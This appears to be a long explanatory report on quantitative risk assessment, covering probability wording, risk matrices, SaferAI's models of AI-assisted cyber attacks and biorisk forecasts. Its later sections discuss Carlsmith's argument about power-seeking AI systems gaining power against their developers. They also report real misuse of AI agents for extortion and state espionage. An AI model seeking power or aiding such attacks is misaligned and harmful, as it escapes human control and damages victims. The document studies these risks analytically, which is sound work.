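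Suppose an assessor had assumed that each fence would lead guards to stop 95% of intruders. If the assessor also treated the fences as independent, an intruder's estimated chance of getting through would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. But guards who are used to false alarms may ignore all three fences, just as one power cut can stop both of the hospital's pumps. A red team that walked up to the fences would have had a good chance of discovering this. It would have been less likely to discover a dishonest employee, and all the thefts of highly enriched uranium or plutonium whose details are known involved insiders.

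Repeated exercises can also supply numbers for a model. If testers smuggle a harmless radioactive source past a border detector in 12 of 60 attempts, the assessor can put the chance of success at 20%, which is a much better-founded estimate than an expert's guess. The tests don't measure how often real smugglers will try, and real smugglers may know a route that the testers don't.

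## Stating the result: numbers, words and risk matrices

Many assessors prefer to state their estimates in words because they think a number would be falsely precise and readers would trust it too much. Others reply that words only hide the estimate. Researchers have tested both views, mostly with questions about world politics.

### What readers understand by "likely"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent of the CIA what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said 65%, while the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a survey reported in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, only about half of the analysts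 and policy staff gave the phrase a probability within ten percentage points of their group's most common answer.

Such misunderstandings can affect decisions. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how US military chiefs in 1961 put the chance of a successful invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in their report only that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

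Kent's remedy was a table that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. US intelligence agencies now have an official scale like this, on which "likely" means 55–80%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 members of the public what range such phrases covered in sentences from intelligence reports. Their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after the phrase. A link to the full scale, or a pop-up, helped much less.

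That scoring was harsh, because someone who read "likely" as 60–75%, inside the official range, scored only 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, gave such answers full marks. The averages rose to 51% for words alone and 82% for words with the numbers in brackets, so printing the numbers still helped.

Official scales also use different words for the same probability. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the US scale with those of NATO and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). An 85% chance is "very likely" on the US scale but only "likely" on the other two.

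Assessors who use language models to summarise reports face a similar problem. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers. The models mostly followed the human pattern, but their average for "possible" was about 51%, compared with 37% for people. The human average is misleading because some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others take it to mean about 50%. Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate at all.

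### What rounding loses

Even if everyone agreed on what the words meant, a scale with few steps could discard useful detail. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project by rounding each forecast to the midpoint of its category and recalculating the Brier scores. With three equal categories, for example, a forecast of 95% became 83%. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

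| Forecasters | Official US scale (7 unequal steps) | 7 equal steps | 3 steps | 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding, but the percentages exaggerate the loss. If a superforecaster gives a 1% chance to an event that does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 17% raises the score to 0.028, about 280 times as high, although both probabilities are on the correct side of 50%. The superforecasters' median losses were smaller, at 55% for three steps and 142% for two.

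These results count against ratings such as "high, medium and low", or the single word "moderate" that the EU's code accepts from AI companies. They are much weaker evidence against the official US scale, which reduced most forecasters' accuracy very little. However, the test assumed that readers would know the midpoint of every category. Real readers often don't, so using words probably reduces accuracy more in practice.

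The results also show a limit to useful precision. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, according to a cautious statistical test. This supports writing "30%" instead of "unlikely", but not writing "31.4%". Training, teamwork and practice were associated with finer distinctions, while education and numeracy made no measurable difference.

### Very small probabilities

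The tournament provides little evidence about risks of one in 10,000. The lowest band that Friedman and colleagues examined ran from 0 to 14%. Rounding within that band made the superforecasters' median score 32% worse, but slightly improved the median for forecasters as a whole. In an account of related research by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. But the 2018 study covered only 380 questions, too few to tell whether one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 is the better estimate for such an event.

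The case for using numbers is that words can't express odds this low. The lowest term on the US scale, "almost no chance", covers 1–5%, so every core damage estimate for a US reactor falls below the scale. Readers also tend to overestimate low probabilities expressed in words, according to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. European medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of earlier studies, found that people took the word to mean about 10% on average.

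### Do numbers make people overconfident?

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers mislead the people who receive them. National security officials and people recruited online read plans for actions such as a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, and others read that the chance was 65%. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, those given the number should have been keener to act.

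Seeing numbers reduced support for acting by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale among the online participants, and by 0.8 points in a group of 199 officials. In the main group of 208 officials, support fell by only 0.1 points, which could easily have been chance. People who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for further information.

Some of this caution may have come from how the researchers converted words into numbers. In one version of the rescue plan, they replaced an "unlikely" risk to civilians with 35%, but an earlier review they cite found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The plan with numbers may therefore have sounded more dangerous. However, participants who read the words saw them in order on a scale, which may have reduced the difference.

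A second experiment tested people who produce estimates, asking them 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Participants answered using either percentages or seven set phrases. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, although the gap fell to 6–8% under other ways of scoring the phrases. The percentage group gave more answers close to 0 or 100%, which explained the gap. Among the more accurate half of participants, there was no significant difference between percentages and phrases.

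Numbers therefore seem to encourage overconfidence, but more in the people who give them than in the people who read them. The problem may shrink with practice, since the Good Judgment forecasters had plenty of practice and generally did better with numbers. An assessor can let experts practise on questions with known answers before asking for their risk estimates.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other and a rating in each cell. It is popular because it gives a clear ranking without much calculation. A review in the trade magazine JPT covered 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices as best practice, each with its own example.

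Tony Cox, one of the critics of the terrorism models, analysed the mathematics of risk matrices in 2008. In the simplest case, both axes run from 0 to 1 and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard rates low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 | Low |
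| B | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.051 | Medium |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Low |

Hazard B has a higher rating than A, although B's risk is about a fifth of A's. A and C have the same rating, although A's risk is 2,400 times C's.

The number of mistakes this matrix makes depends on how likelihood and severity are distributed across the hazards. If the two are unrelated and evenly spread, it ranks about 58% of random pairs correctly and 5% wrongly, and gives the rest the same rating. But in many workplaces the frequent accidents are minor and the severe ones are rare. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, points out that a random ranking can then be better than the matrix.

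Suppose the likelihood and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75, and risk is their product. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 has a risk of 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 has a risk of only 0.065, but the matrix rates it medium. Every low-rated hazard in this example has a higher risk than every medium-rated one, so whenever the matrix gives two hazards different ratings, it ranks them in the wrong order.

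In a better design, each step on either axis stands for the same multiple, such as ten times as likely or ten times as severe. One step up in likelihood then offsets one step down in severity, and the designer can give cells with similar risks the same rating. Even so, with tenfold steps, two hazards in the same cell can differ in risk by a factor of up to 100. An assessor who has numbers for both axes loses nothing by multiplying them and reporting the result.

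### One number for an uncertain frequency

A single probability can hide how little the analysts know. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a reactor's core damage frequency has a 5% chance of being below one in a million per year and a 5% chance of being above one in 10,000. They assume a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. The median is one in 100,000, which means the true frequency is equally likely to be above or below that figure. The mean is higher, at about one in 37,000 (2.7 × 10⁻⁵), because the highest possible values pull it up.

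An analyst could honestly report either figure. If the regulator's limit were one in 50,000, the plant would pass on the median and fail on the mean. The gap grows as knowledge shrinks, as the second column of figures shows for a plant with the same median and a wider range:

| | Siu and colleagues' example | Wider range |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that the frequency is below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
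| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mean | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5% chance that the frequency is above | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the frequency is below the mean | 76% | 92% |

The US nuclear regulator compares the mean with its limits because the mean is a single figure that partly reflects uncertainty. Its staff discussed adding a second test, such as one based on the 90th percentile, but decided against it. The mean is the right figure for estimating how many accidents to expect across many such plants. But in the wider example, 88% of the mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, where analysts usually know least.

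### When a number closes an open question

Some critics object to single probabilities altogether. Friedman and colleagues quote John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that on some matters "We simply do not know." They also quote Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook and asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. The rounding results are a fairly good answer to Lowenthal's question for political events a few months away, but not to Keynes's objection for events without precedent.

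Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher, argued in *Nature* in 2010 that experts may know what could happen but not how likely it is, may disagree about which outcomes matter, or may not know what could happen at all. He wanted advisers in such cases to present several conclusions, each with the assumptions behind it. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz had earlier argued that when facts are uncertain, values conflict and stakes are high, the people affected should help judge the evidence.

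On this view, a single number can make an unsettled question look settled. If the hospital's board hears that the battery carries a risk of €33,000 a year from ward fires, it may not notice that somebody has converted patients' deaths into euros, or that nobody has looked at flooding.

An analyst can meet much of this objection by giving ranges and running sensitivity tests, which change one assumption at a time and recalculate the result. The analyst can also report deaths and money separately, so that readers can weigh them by their own values. These steps don't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of, but neither does leaving out the number. Friedman and colleagues add that nobody can sensibly support a risky decision without believing that success is probable enough to make it worthwhile. A hospital that installs the battery has therefore accepted some view of the risk, even if nobody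 has written it down.

The critics' case is strongest when the plausible range is so wide that it could justify any decision. Reporting the middle of that range would mislead the board. The analyst should report the whole range, or use Kent's "possible" without a modifier, and say what information would narrow it.

### An honest statement of a result

A reader needs to know which event an estimate covers and over what period, because "a 1% risk" could refer to a year or to the lifetime of a plant. The analyst should give a range with the estimate and state whether it is a mean or a median. The analyst should also explain which inputs came from records and which from judgment, what the assessment leaves out, and which assumptions could change the decision. Siu and colleagues recommend that analysts make their estimates as realistic as possible and leave decision makers to add a safety margin.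 If both add one, nobody can tell how large the total margin is.

For the hospital battery, the result could look like this:

> We expect a battery fire to reach the wards about once in 1,200 years, or about a 0.08% chance a year. This is a mean, and we are 90% confident that the true figure is between once in 400 and once in 10,000 years. The pump failure rates come from test records, but the one-in-four chance that a fire escapes the battery room is our own judgment. If that chance is really one in two, a fire would reach the wards about once in 600 years. These figures leave out flooding, which we have not assessed. If flooding caused a ward fire once in 500 years, the total would be about once in 350 years. Better drains could then prevent more fires than a separate power supply for one pump.

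## A worked AI case: cyber attacks

An AI developer that wanted to predict how much damage criminals will do with its latest model would have to estimate how many will use it, what they will attack and how often they will succeed. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, made one of the first attempts at such an estimate in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine structured risk models of AI-assisted attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the method.

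### Four factors multiplied together

Each model computes the expected damage per year:

Risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

Suppose 100 criminal groups make 10 attempts a year each, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.04 × $1 million, or $40 million a year. If AI lets each group make 15 attempts and raises the success rate to 6%, the damage rises to $90 million.

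The extra $50 million is harder to divide between the two changes. More attempts alone would add $20 million, as would a higher success rate, and the other $10 million appears only when both change. SaferAI divides the increase using Shapley values, a rule for sharing a joint result among the factors that produced it, applied to the logarithm of the risk. Here both factors rose by half, so each gets an equal share.

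To choose what to model, SaferAI sorted attacks by attacker, target and type, which gave 560 combinations. It removed unrealistic and duplicate ones, favoured attacks that were already common, and kept only those in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. That left nine scenarios. For each, it first estimated a baseline, meaning the damage in a world where AI gives attackers no significant help.

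The paper sets out one baseline in full, in which gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized firms through a software flaw, steal and encrypt the firm's data, and demand a ransom. SaferAI started from about 200 ransomware gangs of this size. It assumed that 40% of them target such firms, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about 10 gangs. Each gang makes about 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has nine steps that can fail, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success, so only 6.4% of attempts succeed. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, which brings total losses to about $102 million a year.

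The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between three calculations, which gave 150 a year based on a gang's working capacity, 350 based on its past successes, and 400 based on the income it would need to stay motivated. The 350 could be several times too high. It comes from multiplying three or four successful attacks per person by ten people, but some of the evidence was for attacks per "affiliate", which can be a whole gang. Readers can find this problem because SaferAI wrote down every step, whereas they would have had nothing to check if an expert had just answered "about 200".

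SaferAI also compared the baseline with real payments. The modelled gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling that up to all such gangs gives about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. The result is encouraging, but the scaling assumes that all the gangs earn about the same, and ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage.

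Outside experts reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This was a good idea, but one reviewer and three errors make a very small test. It also didn't test whether he would notice a missing attack route. Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term for unlisted routes, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. If unlisted routes gave attackers a separate 2% chance, the success rate would rise from 6.4% to 1 − (0.936 × 0.98), or 8.3%, and the damage would be almost 30% higher.

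### From benchmark scores to attacks

To estimate uplift, SaferAI linked these factors to an AI model's performance on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. SaferAI asked experts to estimate each factor's value if a particular task were the hardest one an AI model could solve. Once experts have answered for a range of tasks, anyone can use a new model's scores to estimate the damage without consulting the experts again.

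The benchmarks are a poor match for some of the factors. Neither tests whether an AI model can deceive an employee or negotiate a ransom. SaferAI linked Cybench to the chance that a victim pays, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well the attacker can encrypt the data. Many of the experts said it was hard to draw conclusions about negotiation from such tasks.

Converting a real model's score is also difficult. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI knew of came from an OpenAI system that had found five of the flaws. SaferAI had used a language model to help rank the tasks by difficulty from 1 (easiest) to 47, and those five ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would bring the total to 120, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and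 nothing harder. The system had actually solved only two of those 14, plus three that SaferAI had ranked as much harder.

The experts were therefore estimating what criminals could do with a hypothetical AI model that can complete every task up to a certain difficulty and none above it. Either the difficulty ranking was wrong or the real system's abilities didn't fit on a single scale. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect and that their leaderboard data was out of date.

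### What the models found

SaferAI compared each baseline with two levels of AI: the best available in late 2025, and a "saturated" level at which AI reliably solves all the tasks in both benchmarks. It assumed that attackers could get round any safeguards and that defenders would not improve. The table shows the direction of the change from each baseline with late-2025 AI.

| Attackers | Attack | Total risk | Chance of success |
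|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Phishing emails and altered invoices | Up, by more than in any other scenario | Up |
| One to three criminals | Data theft with bought passwords | Up | No improvement |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell | Up | Up |
| About ten professionals | Overloading an online service | Up | Up |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware at smaller firms | Up | Up |
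| About ten professionals | Ransomware at large firms | Down | Up |
| Leading national hacking teams | Power cuts at a regional utility | Up | Up |
| Leading national hacking teams | Power cuts at a large utility | Up | Up |
| A top state's best unit | Espionage at a defence company | Down | No improvement |

The increase in seven of nine scenarios is less informative than it looks, because SaferAI had left out attacks in which it expected little uplift. The two decreases are also doubtful. A language model supplied most of the estimates. Its explanation was that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but part of each decrease came from how its estimates expressed uncertainty.

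For quantities such as the number of gangs, SaferAI's method calculates the average as (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6. Suppose the baseline's most likely value is 10 gangs and its range is 1 to 40. The average is then 13.5. If the language model keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 7 and 13, the average falls to 10 and the calculated risk drops by about a quarter. Something like this happened when the language model's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's.

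No single factor explained most of the uplift across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor, because the language model predicted that fear of detection and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. The paper lists all of the language model's estimates for ransomware at smaller firms. The table multiplies the most likely values, as in the baseline calculation.

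| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| **Damage per year** | **about $100 million** | **about $260 million** | **about $590 million** |

The higher chance of success accounts for about 60% of the first increase under the Shapley rule. That chance rose because small improvements at several steps of the attack multiplied, although no single step became much easier.

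SaferAI's main results come from a simulation that represents each scenario as a Bayesian network and draws values from the estimated ranges 100,000 times. For late-2025 AI, 90% of the results fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, a range of about 200-fold. The most likely result was $103 million. The baseline of $102 million was calculated differently, by multiplying the most likely values, so the similarity of the two figures does not mean that AI made no difference. The same multiplication for late-2025 AI gives $260 million.

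Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help with comparisons and priorities. They are partly right, for the same reason that reactor models are better at comparing designs than at estimating total risk. Dividing the risk with AI by the risk without it cancels an error in the baseline number of gangs, but not an error in the estimated effect of AI.

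Analysts can also use the models to decide where to look for sudden changes. In the scenario with a large utility, the language model estimated that late-2025 AI was not yet much help with sophisticated attacks, but that AI able to solve all the BountyBench tasks probably would be. The results gave no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware gangs to move from small victims to large ones.

### Nine experts and a language model

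SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, giving private estimates before and after a discussion, but covered only one scenario, ransomware at smaller firms. Even so, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates in each round, because the scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability. The process took weeks or months.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. Some thought AI would attract few new gangs because the main obstacle was not technical. Newcomers need a reputation, and one ransomware supplier had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new gangs to manage without such a supplier. The discussion therefore identified a question to investigate, whether new gangs need a supplier, that a single estimate of total damage might not have revealed.

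The experts also differed in how well they allowed for being wrong. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range. SaferAI measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave a value only a third of the no-AI baseline, perhaps after overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

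For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different specialists. To test this method, it also had the model estimate the scenario that the human experts had covered. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of gangs, the attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3% of the human figure. The actual difference in estimated uplift was sometimes more than tenfold.

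The language model was also less consistent in some ways. It sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI, even though under its instructions that AI could do everything the less capable one could. Its five specialists agreed with each other more than the humans did, which may only mean that they were too similar.

Eight of the nine scenarios therefore depend on an estimator that differed greatly from human experts in the one scenario where SaferAI compared them. The humans were not necessarily closer to the truth. A minority of very high simulated results raised their average uplift above three-quarters of the results.

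### Would it be better to ask for the total?

A critic of this approach would show experts the AI model, describe what it can do, and ask them directly how much damage it is likely to cause in a year. The experts could then consider anything they think important. SaferAI's formula leaves out several things that could change the answer greatly. Criminals may launch many more attacks if the attacks pay well, defenders may spend more on security if they are losing a lot of money, the easiest victims may run out, or governments may step in. Brown and Cox made a similar objection to terrorism models that ignored attackers' reactions.

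The invented example shows how much such reactions could matter:

| Reaction after AI raises attempts and success | Calculation | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 × 15 × 0.06 × $1 million | $90 million |
| Profits attract 50 more groups | 150 × 15 × 0.06 × $1 million | $135 million |
| Defenders bring success back to 4% | 100 × 15 × 0.04 × $1 million | $60 million |
| Both | 150 × 15 × 0.04 × $1 million | $90 million |

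SaferAI replies that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that its experts said so. Two experts may answer a broad question differently because they imagined different attacks, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. A model with separate factors also shows where the risk comes from. A security team that learns only that AI will cause $90 million of damage doesn't know whether to prepare for more attacks or for more effective ones.

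The critic can fairly reply to the point about disagreement that if experts agree on every factor but would still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine. SaferAI chose the formula, so that disagreement would not show up in its model. Murray and colleagues accept part of this argument in the method paper. They write that splitting a question can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate, and that it is better not to split when this would add more error than it removes.

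They also concede that the number of attackers should probably rise with the chance of success, while their model treats the two as independent, which can bias the result. If two futures are equally likely, one might have 50 groups that succeed 2% of the time and the other 150 groups that succeed 10% of the time. The averages are 100 groups and 6%, which give $90 million in damage at 15 attempts per group. But the damage would be $15 million in the first future and $225 million in the second, an average of $120 million. SaferAI's simulation takes all the values in each run from the same expert, so it does reflect that some experts are more pessimistic than others about everything. Modelling the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success would require more estimates from the experts, which might be poor.

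SaferAI has not compared the two approaches for cyber attacks, mainly because experts' time is expensive. Earlier experiments on splitting questions don't settle which works better, because they used general knowledge questions with fixed answers.

A fair comparison could start with 60 security experts and descriptions of 30 kinds of attack, since with only one or two kinds a method might win by luck. Researchers would randomly assign a third of the experts to estimate next year's total damage from each kind, and another third to estimate the factors, which the researchers would combine using a formula fixed in advance. The rest would estimate the factors, see the calculated total and then adjust it. A year later, the researchers would compare all three sets of estimates with losses recorded by insurers and police, and with a simple forecast that repeats the previous year's losses. They should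 score the ratio between estimate and outcome, so that estimates of $50 million and $200 million count as equally wrong if the true figure is $100 million.

This test would show which method better predicts total damage, but not which better estimates AI's share of it, because nobody can observe the same year without AI. Ordinary year-to-year changes are also large. In one survey that SaferAI used, the average ransom payment rose from $1.5 million to $3.9 million in a year, so a 2.5-fold effect of AI could be hard to see. Trials in which teams attack practice networks with and without AI could measure more directly how AI affects their success rate, but they can't show how many criminals will take up hacking.

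Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to ask experts for both the individual factors and the total. If an expert's factors imply $90 million but the same expert expects a total of $300 million, the assessor can ask what is missing from the model.

### What real attacks add to benchmark scores

Real attacks already give some reason to doubt the language model's estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to run an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month. In SaferAI's baseline, a gang of ten people makes about 17 attempts a month, and the language model estimated that late-2025 AI would raise that number by only 8%. That looks too low, although one case, which became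 known because it was remarkable, is weak evidence about the typical criminal. The campaign also relied on stolen data, which is usually simpler than encrypting the victim's systems as well.

The espionage estimate also looks doubtful. In SaferAI's model, AI from around late 2025 reduced the risk from a top state's hackers. But Jackson and colleagues report Anthropic's finding in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A skilled group was evidently willing to rely on AI, though the campaign doesn't prove that AI made the group more successful.

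Benchmark scores can also fail to show which ability has improved. SaferAI used BountyBench only to measure how well an AI model finds software flaws. If a new model were much better at exploiting flaws but no better at finding them, its BountyBench score would barely change, even though the model could be far more useful to criminals.

Jackson and colleagues want assessors to combine benchmarks with other evidence, such as tests in which people try to misuse a model. Their main concern is thresholds, the levels of risk at which a developer should add safeguards or hold back a model. Most AI companies define these in words. For example, OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, and Google's framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Jackson and colleagues think thresholds should be numerical, so that a company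 can tell when it is getting close to one, but they don't propose a number. They suggest using Bayesian networks to estimate the risk and update the estimate as evidence arrives, and they use AI-assisted phishing as their example.

Suppose a company will add safeguards if it expects an AI model to increase successful phishing attacks by more than 50%. Its analysts think there is a 30% chance that the model doubles them and a 70% chance that it has no effect, so the expected increase is 30%. They then run a trial in which staff receive harmless test emails, and the emails written with the model's help fool many more people. The analysts think this result had an 80% chance if the model doubles successful attacks and a 10% chance if it has no effect. By Bayes' rule, the probability of doubling rises to 77%, which raises the expected increase to 77% as well, so the company has to add the safeguards.

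SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but for the narrower purpose of estimating damage from benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues note that these networks can't estimate everything a full network could, such as how success at one step changes the probability of success at another. A network that uses many kinds of evidence needs more estimates, and a decision can depend on one of them. In the phishing example, if the analysts had put the chance of a misleading trial result at 40% instead of 10%, the expected increase would have been 46%, and the company would not have had to act.

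## AI risks with no agreed chain of events

Security experts agree about how a ransomware attack works, though they disagree about how many ransomware gangs exist. Losing control of an AI system means that it acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. Experts dispute which steps would lead to this, and whether some of those steps are possible at all. They understand the steps of a biological attack better, but there are too few past cases to know how often an attacker would complete them.

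In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about the most capable AI models. They add that most AI risk management standards predate these models, and cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report as one attempt to map what experts agree on.

### Six premises multiplied together

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) tried to turn the worry about losing control of AI into an explicit argument. He started from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI system whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended might try to gain power and keep it. He contrasted such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

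He set out six premises about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
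| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought he should perhaps add a percentage point or two for disasters that did not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He reported that using low and high probabilities for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

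Someone who rejects the 5% can still use the argument to say which premise they would change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A reader who now regards the first premise as true, and accepts Carlsmith's other figures, can replace its 65% with 100%, which raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. When Carlsmith revised his own estimate, he announced only the new total, so readers could not see which premises had changed.

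Other analysts divide the path differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and treats having the wrong goals and seeking power as separate steps. The path also depends on how people respond. Carlsmith expected early incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and better safety practices, which might or might not be enough.

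### Does a long argument understate the risk?

Some critics think that multiplying many probabilities makes a danger look smaller than it is. Carlsmith cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". One cause is that people hesitate to give very high probabilities. Suppose an outcome depends on six steps, each 98% certain, so its true probability is 89%. A forecaster who never gives any step more than 90% would put the outcome at 53%. If someone split each step in two, the same forecaster would get 28%, although the true probability would still be 89%.

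This can't explain much of Carlsmith's low total. Only two of his premises have probabilities of 80% or more, and raising both to 100% would increase the total from 5.1% to 6.8%.

A more serious problem is that people may forget to assume the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones. Suppose three steps all depend on whether AI systems are hard to control, and there is a 50% chance that they are. Each step has an 80% probability if they are and a 10% probability if they aren't. Considered alone, each step has a 45% probability, and multiplying the three gives 9%. But if the first step happens, the systems are probably hard to control, so the second step becomes 72% likely and, if that happens too, the third becomes 79% likely. The correct probability of all three steps is therefore 26%. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises could easily be connected this way.

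He replied that a short argument can hide how many things have to go right or wrong, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That agreement is weak evidence because he deliberately kept his answers consistent. He also admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Giving the long version to some forecasters and the short version to others would be a better check.

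Forecasters still disagree when they estimate the total risk directly. In the persuasion tournament, the typical AI specialist's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the typical superforecaster's.

### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study of the risk of biological misuse. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI models reached particular levels of ability, and how various safeguards would change it.

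In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated a baseline risk of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

History can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because fifty years without such an epidemic would have an 86% chance at the lower rate and a 47% chance at the higher one. The fivefold increase is also an imperfect estimate of uplift. If AI matches top virologists by 2028, it will probably have improved quickly in other ways too, and the experts may have allowed for that.

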